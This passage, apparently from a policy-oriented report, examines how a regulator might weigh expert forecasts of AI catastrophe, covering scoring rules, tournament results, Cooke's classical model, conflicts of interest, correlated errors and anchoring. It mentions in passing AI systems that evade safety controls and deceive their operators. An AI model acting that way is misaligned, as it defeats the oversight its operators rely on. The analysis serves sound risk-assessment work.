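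| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |

A forecaster gets the best expected result under either the Brier score or the log score by stating the probability she believes. If she thinks an event is 80% likely, her expected Brier score is 0.16 if she says 80%, but 0.20 if she says either 60% or 100%. The two scores differ most for rare events. If an event happens, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%, while the log score is twice as bad for the second. A forecast of zero for an event that happens gets an infinitely bad log score, which later successes can't offset.

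Average scores are comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions, as Hanea and colleagues point out. Someone who correctly gives 50% to every coin toss has an average Brier score of 0.25. Someone who gives 1% to each event in a series that never happens scores 0.0001, but she may simply have had easier questions.

Calibration is only one part of accuracy. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events she rates at 80% happen. She can achieve this without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

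### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to connect forecasting records with estimates of extinction risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, some of which would resolve within two years and some not until 2100.

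Superforecasters and domain experts first forecast alone, then discussed their answers with others of their own type. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of domain experts, and the merged groups debated and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions for 2024 and 2030, and paid bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and predicting other participants' forecasts well.

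The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, but estimates varied widely within each group. According to AI as Normal Technology, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. With a limit of 5%, the activity would pass on either group's median, but it would fail under the worst-case rule if the regulator admitted even one expert from the top quarter.

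The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, in percentage points, and least about nuclear war. The median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

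The groups differed in more than forecasting experience. Readers commenting on the announcement cited figures from the full report showing that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The same readers reported that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI risk is a prominent concern in that movement, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. Several participants wrote that the discussions took a lot of effort and that replies were slow, so the format may partly explain the lack of persuasion.

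The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when the right answer won't be known soon enough to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. That pattern fits this explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will be manageable for some years and dangerous later.

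### What the participants got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing earlier research, had written that anyone who relied on these forecasts should use the forecasting specialists' rather than the AI experts'. The tournament's results so far do not support that preference.

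Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved. The first three rows cover benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
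| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the ratio between the products of the two columns. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some other subjects. For instance, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

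Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. An expert can therefore build a good record by expecting little to change, and a regulator should check how many of the expert's successes came this way. The median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat the no-change formula, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

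### Accuracy and long-run estimates

A regulator would most like to know whether accurate forecasters give higher or lower estimates of catastrophe. In the tournament, the institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of every long-run risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. It concludes that accuracy on short-run questions provides limited evidence so far about whose long-run estimates to believe.

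A later survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, supports the same conclusion. It compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group's forecasts for 2025 were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results could mean that short-run skill has no bearing on estimates of catastrophe, or that the tests were too weak to reveal a connection. There were only 38 questions, spread over several subjects, and they may have been the wrong ones. A comment on the tournament announcement quotes a finding that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. When both sides make the same prediction, the outcome cannot show which side is right about 2100.

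The next questions resolve in 2030, and superforecasters and experts do differ on one of them, which asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. Even a result that clearly favoured the experts would test only their forecasts of the arrival of powerful AI, which is at most one factor in an estimate of catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that too few questions have resolved to measure calibration even for forecasts of when such AI will arrive.

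Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In the tournament, the forecasters who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. The method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it relies on more effort bringing forecasters closer to the truth, which they doubt happens for AI extinction. They add that forecasters in a future tournament could start from the published medians of this one. A regulator should not treat reciprocal accuracy as a track record, because it measures how well an expert knows her colleagues' opinions, and the whole group can be wrong.

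### Forecasters who never go below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor think no realistic track record could expose a forecaster who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

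F is better by construction, but only one question in a hundred has a true probability under 1%, and even there the expected difference in scores is tiny. Averaged over all questions, F's expected advantage is about 0.000025 under the log score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score. Luck affects the scores far more, because the two answer different questions and F might draw several hard ones while G draws easy ones. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would need to answer on the order of 10⁸ questions under the log score, or 10¹² under the Brier score. These figures omit constant factors, which raise them to about two billion and two trillion.

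The result depends heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions. If a regulator gives both the same questions, their scores are identical on every question whose true probability is 1% or more, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison.

G's floor, *f*, is 1%. When a question's true probability, *p*, is below *f*, F's log score is better than G's by about *f* − *p* if the event does not happen, and G's is better by ln(*f* / *p*) if it does. Averaged over both outcomes and over all values of *p* between 0 and *f*, F's expected advantage per question, *m*, is about *f* / 4, and the variance of the advantage, *v*, is also about *f* / 4. The same steps for the Brier score give *m* = *f*² / 3 and *v* = *f*³ / 3.

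After *n* independent questions, F's expected lead is *n* × *m*, with a standard deviation of √(*n* × *v*). She has about a 95% chance of being ahead when the lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so:

*n* = 1.645² × *v* / *m*²

With *f* = 0.01, this is 2.71 × 4 / 0.01, or roughly 1,100 questions, under the log score, and 2.71 × 3 / 0.01, or roughly 800, under the Brier score. Those numbers apply if every question concerns an event with a chance below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one question in a hundred is informative, and F and G need about a hundred times as many questions.

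| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 10⁸ | about 10¹² |
| Same questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same questions, all probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

Even 800 questions about rare events are a lot for one expert to answer, and the calculation makes the test look more powerful than it would be in practice. It assumes that the events are independent and that F knows every true probability, which no real forecaster does. Only about four or five of the events are likely to happen, so the figures are approximate, and one event more or fewer could change the result. But they are far below the hundred million that led Narayanan and Kapoor to call the habit undetectable. An institution could reach 800 by running rare-event questions for several years and having many experts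 answer the same set.

### A simpler test

A regulator can also test one forecaster without comparing her with anyone. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% was the right probability for each event, the chance that none would happen was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The regulator would have fairly good evidence that her forecasts were too high.

This test needs roughly three divided by the stated probability in events, or about 3,000 events for forecasts of 0.1% and three million for forecasts of one in a million. It is also poor at detecting mild exaggeration. If an estimator gave each of 300 events a 1% chance and the true chance was 0.5%, there would be only a 22% chance that none of them happened.

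High forecasts are much easier to test. If an expert gives 20% to each of 14 independent events and none happens, the chance of that outcome under her own forecasts was 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. For a regulator with a tolerance limit of 5%, it doesn't matter if an expert says 1% when the truth is one in a million, because both figures are under the limit. The error that matters is saying 20% when the truth is below 5%, and a few dozen suitable questions could reveal whether an expert tends to make it. Narayanan and Kapoor's statistical objection is therefore strongest where the limit is very low, for example one in 100,000.

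Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts up. For example, a forecaster might think the chance of an event is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. Her best answer under a proper scoring rule is the mean, 0.37%, but they note that the middle value, 0.1%, may be closer to what most people mean by her "true belief". A regulator can avoid the ambiguity by asking for the whole range as well as a single figure.

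### Why a record on other rare events may not carry over

Finding enough rare events is easier than finding ones that resemble AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record would not make anyone believe her, because the two tasks are so different. They argue that predicting extinction from AI is just as different from anything forecasters have gotten right.

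Most rare events that a regulator could use to test forecasters have some history. A forecaster asked about dam failures or bank collapses can look up how often they occurred and adjust for present conditions. Her skill lies mostly in choosing the right records and staying close to them. People who disagree about AI catastrophe disagree about whether AI will break with past experience, and practice with historical records does little to settle that. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

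A track record is especially misleading if it covers only events that never happened. Someone who put the chance of a worldwide lockdown at one in a million every year would have had a nearly perfect score until 2020. If a regulator tested experts only on disasters that did not occur, those who dismissed every danger, including any real ones, would score best. The test set should therefore include kinds of events that sometimes happen.

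Some forecasting habits probably do carry over from other subjects to AI. In the tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If an expert had repeatedly given 20% to accidents and outbreaks that almost never happened, the regulator would have reason to ask whether her 20% for AI catastrophe came from a general habit of giving high figures for danger. A good record on such questions would remove that suspicion, but it would not show that she is right about AI.

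### How Cooke's classical model works

Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by their performance on a test of this kind. It is best known from risk studies with little data, such as estimates of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Before answering the real question, the experts answer test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each one, an expert usually gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

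Her three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, these intervals should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Let *p*ₖ be these expected shares, *s*ₖ the observed shares, and *N* the number of test questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the steps as follows.

The first step measures the mismatch:

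*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ × ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

The calibration score, *C*, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. Analysts calculate it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score of 1 is best, and a score near 0 means that chance is a poor explanation for the tested expert's mismatch.

The information score, *I*, measures how precise she is. For each question the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of that range covered by interval *k*, the score is the average over all questions of:

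Σ *p*ₖ × ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

Narrower intervals give a higher information score, *I*. An expert's weight is proportional to *I* times the calibration score, *C*, if *C* meets a cut-off, and is zero otherwise. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest *C* × *I* on the test questions.

In an invented example, three experts answer 20 test questions, each with a range from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same three values for every question. The cut-off is 0.05.

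| Expert | Her three values | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 61% |
| Bolder | 30, 50, 70 | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 39% |
| Overconfident | 45, 50, 55 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0% |

The overconfident expert expected 10% of the answers to fall outside her outer values, but half of them did. Her calibration score is so low that she would have had almost no influence even without the cut-off. The cut-off matters more for the bolder expert, who would lose all her weight if the analyst raised it to 0.3. The result would then depend only on the cautious expert's estimates.

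### Evidence that the weights work

Early evidence for the model came largely from Cooke and his collaborator Louis Goossens, who compared performance weights with simple averaging in 45 studies and favoured the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and Goossens scored both methods using the same questions and the same measure that had set the weights, which gave the weights an unfair advantage.

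A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to compare the methods. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* describes how Eggstaff and colleagues did this for 62 studies, splitting each study's test questions into two parts in every possible way. The commentary, by researchers who had used the model themselves, presents the results as clearly favourable to performance weights. *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, in Resources, presents them the same way.

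*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of the model made between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, although the studies had chosen them for their knowledge. Weighting the experts' judgments by performance was more accurate and more informative than weighting them equally. A regulator that checks credentials but not calibration should probably expect many of its experts to be overconfident or biased too.

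This evidence concerns quantities, such as a temperature or a cost. Hanea and colleagues point out that it does not cover the probabilities of events, which need many more questions to test reliably. A forecast of a quantity can be close or far off, but an event either happens or does not, so each answer provides less information. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that ten test questions are too few to establish whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Published applications of Cooke's model have used between 5 and 55 test questions.

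### Test questions for AI catastrophe

No question about AI catastrophe has a known answer yet, so a regulator would have to test experts on the parts of their estimates. It could withhold the results of a new AI system's safety tests and ask specialists to predict them. A cybersecurity expert could estimate how many hospitals will report ransomware attacks in the next year, and a virologist could estimate how many laboratory accidents an official register recorded last year. The answers to these questions are quantities, so Cooke's method applies. They also resemble the inputs to the kind of risk model Murray and colleagues propose, in which each expert's calibration directly affects the result.

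Another weakness of AI test questions is that many of their answers depend on the same thing. If language models improve faster than everyone expects, an expert who was sensibly uncertain will miss on benchmark scores, prices and dates together. Cooke's calibration score assumes that the questions are independent, so this one surprise would make her look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. He estimates that sets of 18 to 21 test questions in three social science studies contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

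Adding more questions of the same kind does not solve this. Under Calleo's assumptions, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, then however many there are, they provide no more information than about 15 independent questions. The tournament's AI questions may well have been correlated, since both groups were surprised in the same direction on all four.

Correcting for dependence between questions can change which expert gets the most weight. Suppose the 20 questions in the earlier example were worth only 12.5 independent ones. Dividing the bolder expert's mismatch by 1.6 raises her calibration score from 0.27 to 0.48 and her weight from 39% to about 54%, which is more than the cautious expert's. The regulator should publish its assumption about dependence and show the result under at least one alternative. Calleo finds that plausible amounts of dependence would move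 more than 5% of the total weight in 29% to 44% of 45 published studies.

Critics of Cooke's model also complain that the weights depend heavily on which test questions the analyst chooses. In AI, that choice could favour one side. People who expected rapid progress would do well on questions about benchmark scores from 2022 to 2025, while people who expect no disasters would do well on questions about disasters that never happened. The regulator should draw its questions from several subjects and fix the list before it knows which experts will take part. It should also give the same test to experts whose estimates are low.

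Good calibration on such questions is a reason to trust an expert's figures for the inputs she was tested on. The regulator should not apply her score to the last step, from loss of control to extinction, because no one has found a test question for it. If she falls below the cut-off, the regulator would do better to exclude only her figures for the inputs on which she failed the test. Excluding her from the whole exercise because she misjudged the price of computer chips could lose the best available reasoning about the last step.

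## Judging whether estimates are independent

An expert who does well on test questions may still have a reason to skew her estimate of AI catastrophe, or may have taken the figure from somebody else. People would say in either case that her estimate is not independent, but a regulator has to check for the two problems separately. A retired professor with no money in AI who repeats a newspaper's figure has no stake in the decision, but her estimate adds no information to the newspaper's. An engineer at an AI company may work out a figure alone from her own experiments, but her employer could lose money if it is high.

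### Disclosure, exclusion and balance

A stake is anything an expert would gain or lose from the regulator's decision, such as a salary, shares, a grant or a public reputation. The regulator can require her to disclose it, exclude her because of it, or put her on a panel with people who have opposing stakes.

| Estimator | Disclosure | Exclusion | Balanced panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's employee | Enters, and states her pay, shares and any limits on what she may say | Stays out, unless the rule exempts unique knowledge | Enters if someone with an opposite stake does |
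| Campaigner for a ban | Enters, and states her public position and who pays her | Stays out if the rule covers more than money from AI companies | Enters opposite an employee or investor |
| Grantee of a safety funder | Enters, and states the grant and when it is up for renewal | Stays out if the rule covers funders with a view on AI policy | Enters, usually on the campaigner's side |
| Investor in an AI company | Enters, and states her holding | Stays out unless she sells | Enters, usually on the employee's side |

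Disclosing an expert's stake loses no information, but readers must guess how much the stake changed the estimate. Disclosure can also make advice worse. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guess was higher. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not have to, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

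Excluding experts with a stake avoids the guesswork, but the effect depends on the decision rule. Suppose the employee estimates 0.5%, the investor 1%, the grantee 15% and the campaigner 30%, while three experts without a stake estimate 2%, 3% and 4%.

| Policy | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Admit all seven | 7.9% | 30% |
| Exclude the employee and the investor | 10.8% | 30% |
| Exclude all four people with a stake | 3% | 4% |
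| Balance the employee against the grantee | 4.9% | 15% |

Under the worst-case rule with a 5% limit, the activity passes only if the regulator excludes everyone with a stake. This exclusion applies to both sides, but only removing the grantee and the campaigner changes the outcome, because removing the employee and the investor does not affect the highest estimate. Giving each side one seat does not make their biases the same size either, so the average still depends on who fills each seat. If the campaigner replaced the grantee, the average would rise from 4.9% to 7.9%.

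In its 2024 guidance on expert elicitation, the NRC asks experts to disclose even the appearance of a conflict of interest at the start. It also repeats earlier staff advice to exclude candidates with conflicts and choose among the rest on expertise. To identify conflicts, the staff checked whether candidates received income from an organisation that was building the facility or running the assessment, and whether they worked closely with people involved in the assessment. Experts who serve must understand that they do not represent their employers.

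For AI, this advice would normally bar the employee of a company seeking approval, and probably the company's investors. It would bar the grantee if her funder was also paying for the regulator's assessment. The rule against people who work for licence holders or applicants does not cover campaigners, so a regulator that copied only that rule would mostly exclude people who have a reason to give low estimates.

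The staff's list of conflicts also includes professional viewpoints "viewed as unalterable by conflicting data or reason". That could apply to a campaigner who would accept no evidence of safety or an employee who would accept no evidence of danger. But officials could easily abuse this criterion. Karger and colleagues report that neither side of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, so an official could call almost anyone's view in this debate unalterable. A fairer test is whether the expert can name a finding that would change her estimate. If she cannot, the regulator has a reason to treat her view as a conflict.

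### Experts who argue for a position

The NRC allows its experts to take sides on the technical question. Experts acting as proponents defend their own judgements, and integrators combine those judgements, so a committed expert can contribute her best arguments without controlling the answer. The NRC lets one person take several roles but warns that switching completely from advocate to impartial integrator is psychologically difficult.

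Under that model, a campaigner could serve as a proponent because someone else, the integrator, would combine the judgements. Under the worst-case rule, nobody combines them, and the highest proponent's figure decides the outcome. A regulator that uses the worst-case rule therefore needs stricter conflict-of-interest rules for proponents than the NRC does.

Pressure can also come from whoever commissions the work. In a project on coolant leaks at a nuclear plant, NRC staff who had come to observe joined a discussion of failures in which one cause disables two valves. They reasonably wanted to make sure the experts' answers would fit the agency's risk model, but the experts felt pressured. The NRC now suggests that observers stay out of technical discussions and comment at a set time, or that one of them join the panel as a resource expert.

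### When only an insider has the information

People with a stake sometimes know things nobody else does. A developer's staff may be the only people who have seen an unreleased system evade its safety controls, and a grantee may have run the only experiment on a particular failure. Campaigners and investors are less likely to have such knowledge, although an investor with a seat on the developer's board might.

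This is a good reason to hear the insider's evidence, but a weaker one to admit her probability estimate. She can describe what she saw, and people without a stake can estimate what it implies. This approach loses some information if her judgement comes from years of watching systems fail and she cannot put all of it into words.

An insider's estimate is most informative when it goes against her interests. Suppose a company's employees would call a dangerous system low-risk 70% of the time and a safe one low-risk 95% of the time. A low estimate from an employee is then weak evidence of safety, because it is only about 1.4 times as likely if the system is safe (0.95/0.70). A high estimate is stronger evidence of danger, because it is 6 times as likely if the system is dangerous (0.30/0.05). For a campaigner, a low estimate would be the more informative one.

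The regulator can use this pattern only if it knows whether an expert's stake favors a high or a low estimate. An employee may own shares in a rival or be in a dispute with her employer, and a large company may welcome alarming estimates if the resulting rules would hurt smaller competitors. Even a regulator that excludes experts with a stake therefore needs full disclosure before deciding whom to exclude.

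A workable rule is that the regulator should take an expert's evidence but not her number if her income depends on the decision or on the figure she gives, unless her knowledge is unique. This would cover employees and investors, as well as grantees and paid campaigners whose funding would end if they found little risk. An expert whose only stake is a public position should disclose it, and the regulator should keep her estimate. Before leaving out a high estimate on these grounds, the regulator should ask an expert without a stake to examine the argument behind it and give her own figure.

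### How estimates come to share errors

Experts with nothing to gain can still make the same mistake, because they rely on the same sources or learned the same way of thinking. If ten experts base their estimates on one experiment in which AI systems deceived their operators, a flaw in the experiment will bias all ten estimates in the same direction.

Arguments spread between experts in the same way. One participant in the tournament recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's chain of premises and put in their own probabilities. Their totals could differ widely, but if the chain omits a route to catastrophe, all the totals omit it too.

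Experts recruited through one network are more likely to share sources. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The concerned participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community. Carlsmith wrote his report while working for Open Philanthropy. People in one network tend to read the same work, so a regulator should not count Carlsmith's estimate and those of the 11 concerned participants as 12 separate findings, even though nothing here suggests that anyone changed a number to please Open Philanthropy.

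A funder can also affect the results without influencing any estimate. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that the main tournament had no questions about extinction from pathogens because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The precaution was sensible, but it determined which risks received an estimate.

Experts with the same training can make the same errors even if they have never met. For example, forecasters who learned to start from historical frequencies will all underestimate the risk if AI departs from historical patterns, and researchers who learned to reason through long theoretical arguments will all overestimate it if those arguments are misleading.

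Attending the same event can have a similar effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their mean estimate was already about 50% beforehand, so the event only partly explains why their median afterwards was as high as 70%. But if all 89 sent their estimates to a regulator, it would have far fewer than 89 independent assessments of the evidence.

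### Anchoring on 5%

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has seen and adjust it too little. The tournament's organisers gave participants earlier estimates of AI risk as background. A reader of the full tournament report listed seven of these estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The reader suspected that the AI experts, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 3%, had been reluctant to move far from 5%.

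The list shows that the participants had seen the same numbers, so a regulator cannot assume that their answers were independent of earlier estimates. But this doesn't establish that the numbers changed anyone's answer. The superforecasters had the same material, yet their median was below 0.5%. They may be better at resisting anchors, as the reader suggested, or they may have found the arguments weak. Many of the experts had formed their views before the tournament. Their answers also varied widely, so any pull towards 5% was not strong enough to make them agree.

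Another participant, who put the risk at 22%, thought many others treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the pessimists' position and did not want to go higher. If he was right, anchoring lowered the highest estimates, which matter most under the worst-case rule. But this is one person's impression of the others' motives.

An organiser could measure anchoring by showing the earlier figures to a randomly chosen half of the participants and comparing the two halves' answers. The NRC recommends several ways to limit anchoring, though it concedes that nothing eliminates such biases. It advises training experts on bias before they see the data. It also advises interviewers to ask for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best guess, then ask the expert to imagine that the true value is 10% or 15% beyond one of those bounds. An expert who can explain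 how that might happen should revise the bound. For workshops, the NRC suggests two or three minutes of silence after each presentation, so that the other participants can write down where they disagree before anyone speaks.

### How many opinions a panel contains

Suppose *n* experts have errors of the same typical size, *s* (the standard deviation), and the average correlation between two experts' errors is *r*. If *r* is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the error in their average is:

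*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For *k* independent experts it would be *s*² / *k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler derived this result for dependent sources of information in 1985. Survey statisticians use the same correction, which Leslie Kish made standard, when they interview several people from one neighbourhood.

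| Average correlation of errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The upper limit is 1 / *r*. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of further experts takes the count past 2.

Adding a few experts from other schools can help more than adding many from the same school. Suppose ten experts belong to two schools of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each school and none between them. They count as about 2.4 independent opinions. An eleventh expert from either school leaves the count at about 2.4, while one from a third, unrelated school raises it to 2.8.

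Correlated errors make an average less certain than it looks. Suppose ten estimates average 4% and each has a typical error of three percentage points. The average then has a typical error of 0.9 points if the errors are independent, and 2.2 points if the correlation between them (*r*) is 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve and the regulator has no other information, the chance that the true risk exceeds 5% is about 15% in the independent case and 33% in the correlated one. The regulator cannot detect the problem from the spread of the estimates, because a shared error moves them all together. At *r* = 0.5, the usual margin of error, calculated from the spread of the ten estimates, would need to be about 3.3 times larger.

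Nobody can measure *r* for AI catastrophe, since that would require knowing the true risk. Errors on shorter-run questions provide a rough guide. In the tournament, for example, both groups underestimated AI progress on the same four benchmarks and contests. The regulator should therefore try several values of *r* and check whether its conclusion stays the same.

Experts' average estimate can become more accurate even as their effective number of independent opinions falls. Suppose ten experts start with typical errors of three points and a correlation of 0.2, which gives their average a typical error of 1.6 points. After they share their evidence, each expert's typical error falls to two points but the correlation rises to 0.5. Their effective number falls from 3.6 to 1.8, but the typical error of their average also falls slightly, to 1.5 points. If they had shared only their estimates,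 the correlation might have risen just as much without making anyone more accurate, and the typical error of the average would have grown to 2.2 points. Experts should therefore share evidence but not reveal their estimates until everyone has written one down.

### What repeated estimates do to each rule

Repetition can change an average without adding evidence. In the example with nine experts at 1% and one at 20%, the average is 2.9%. If seven of the nine had taken their 1% from the same article, those seven would count as one opinion. The panel would then contain only four separate opinions, with an average of 5.75%, and the activity would exceed a 5% limit.

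Rules that trim extremes are vulnerable too. One such rule discards the highest and lowest tenths of the estimates, rounding down the number discarded at each end, and compares the highest remaining estimate with the regulator's limit.

| Estimates submitted | Average | Highest after trimming | Highest overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1%, one at 20% | 2.9% | 1% | 20% |
| The same, plus two copies of 20% | 5.75% | 20% | 20% |
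| The same 12, plus twenty copies of 1% | 2.8% | 1% | 20% |

If the regulator averages or trims the estimates, two colleagues who repeat the 20% figure can block the activity, and a company can then get it approved again by recruiting twenty people to repeat 1%. The ends of the range stay at 1% and 20% in both cases, so a regulator that uses the worst-case rule can worry less about repeated estimates.

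The regulator still has to consider anchoring. An expert who would have said 20% could say 8% after seeing a lower figure, and if 20% would have been the highest estimate, the top of the range falls. Experts who think alike also tend to produce a narrower range, because their errors are correlated. For ten estimates with normally distributed errors, the gap between the highest and lowest is on average about 3.1 times the standard deviation of the errors if they are independent, but only 2.2 times if the correlation between each pair is 0.5. A narrow range may therefore reflect a panel that has read the same papers rather than a risk that is well understood.

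### Questions for each submission

A screener can put the same questions to everyone who submits an estimate:

- **Who paid?** The author should name whoever funded the work, whoever pays her now and anyone who could gain or lose from the decision. She should also say whether a funder chose the questions or the participants.
- **What had she read?** She should list the estimates and arguments she knew before she settled on her figure, and mark any probability she took from them. The screener can then group submissions that depend on the same source.
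- **Did she fix the number before discussing it?** She should give her first figure, any dated record of it, and the reason for each later change. New evidence is a good reason to change an estimate, but learning that colleagues had given a different figure is not enough by itself.

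## Excluding, weighting or discounting an estimate

Few estimates of AI catastrophe will pass every test. Superforecasters may have an excellent record but know little about AI, while an engineer at an AI company may give detailed reasons but own shares in her employer. A regulator can exclude such an estimate or give it a smaller weight in an average. It can also place the estimate in a lower-confidence tier that counts only when the stakes are high, or discount the estimate according to the estimator's reliability and treat the discounted portion as ignorance.

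### Six estimates and a 5% limit

Suppose a regulator with a tolerance limit of 5% receives six estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. All the figures are invented.

| Label | Estimate | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | A remark in an interview | No reasons |
| B | 0.4% | Superforecasters with a strong record and written reasons | Little knowledge of AI |
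| C | 1% | A published model of misuse | Leaves out every other route, such as loss of control |
| D | 3% | The median of a survey | No reasons |
| E | 12% | A domain expert's detailed argument | No forecasting record |
| F | 25% | A developer's employee, with stated reasons | A disclosed financial interest |

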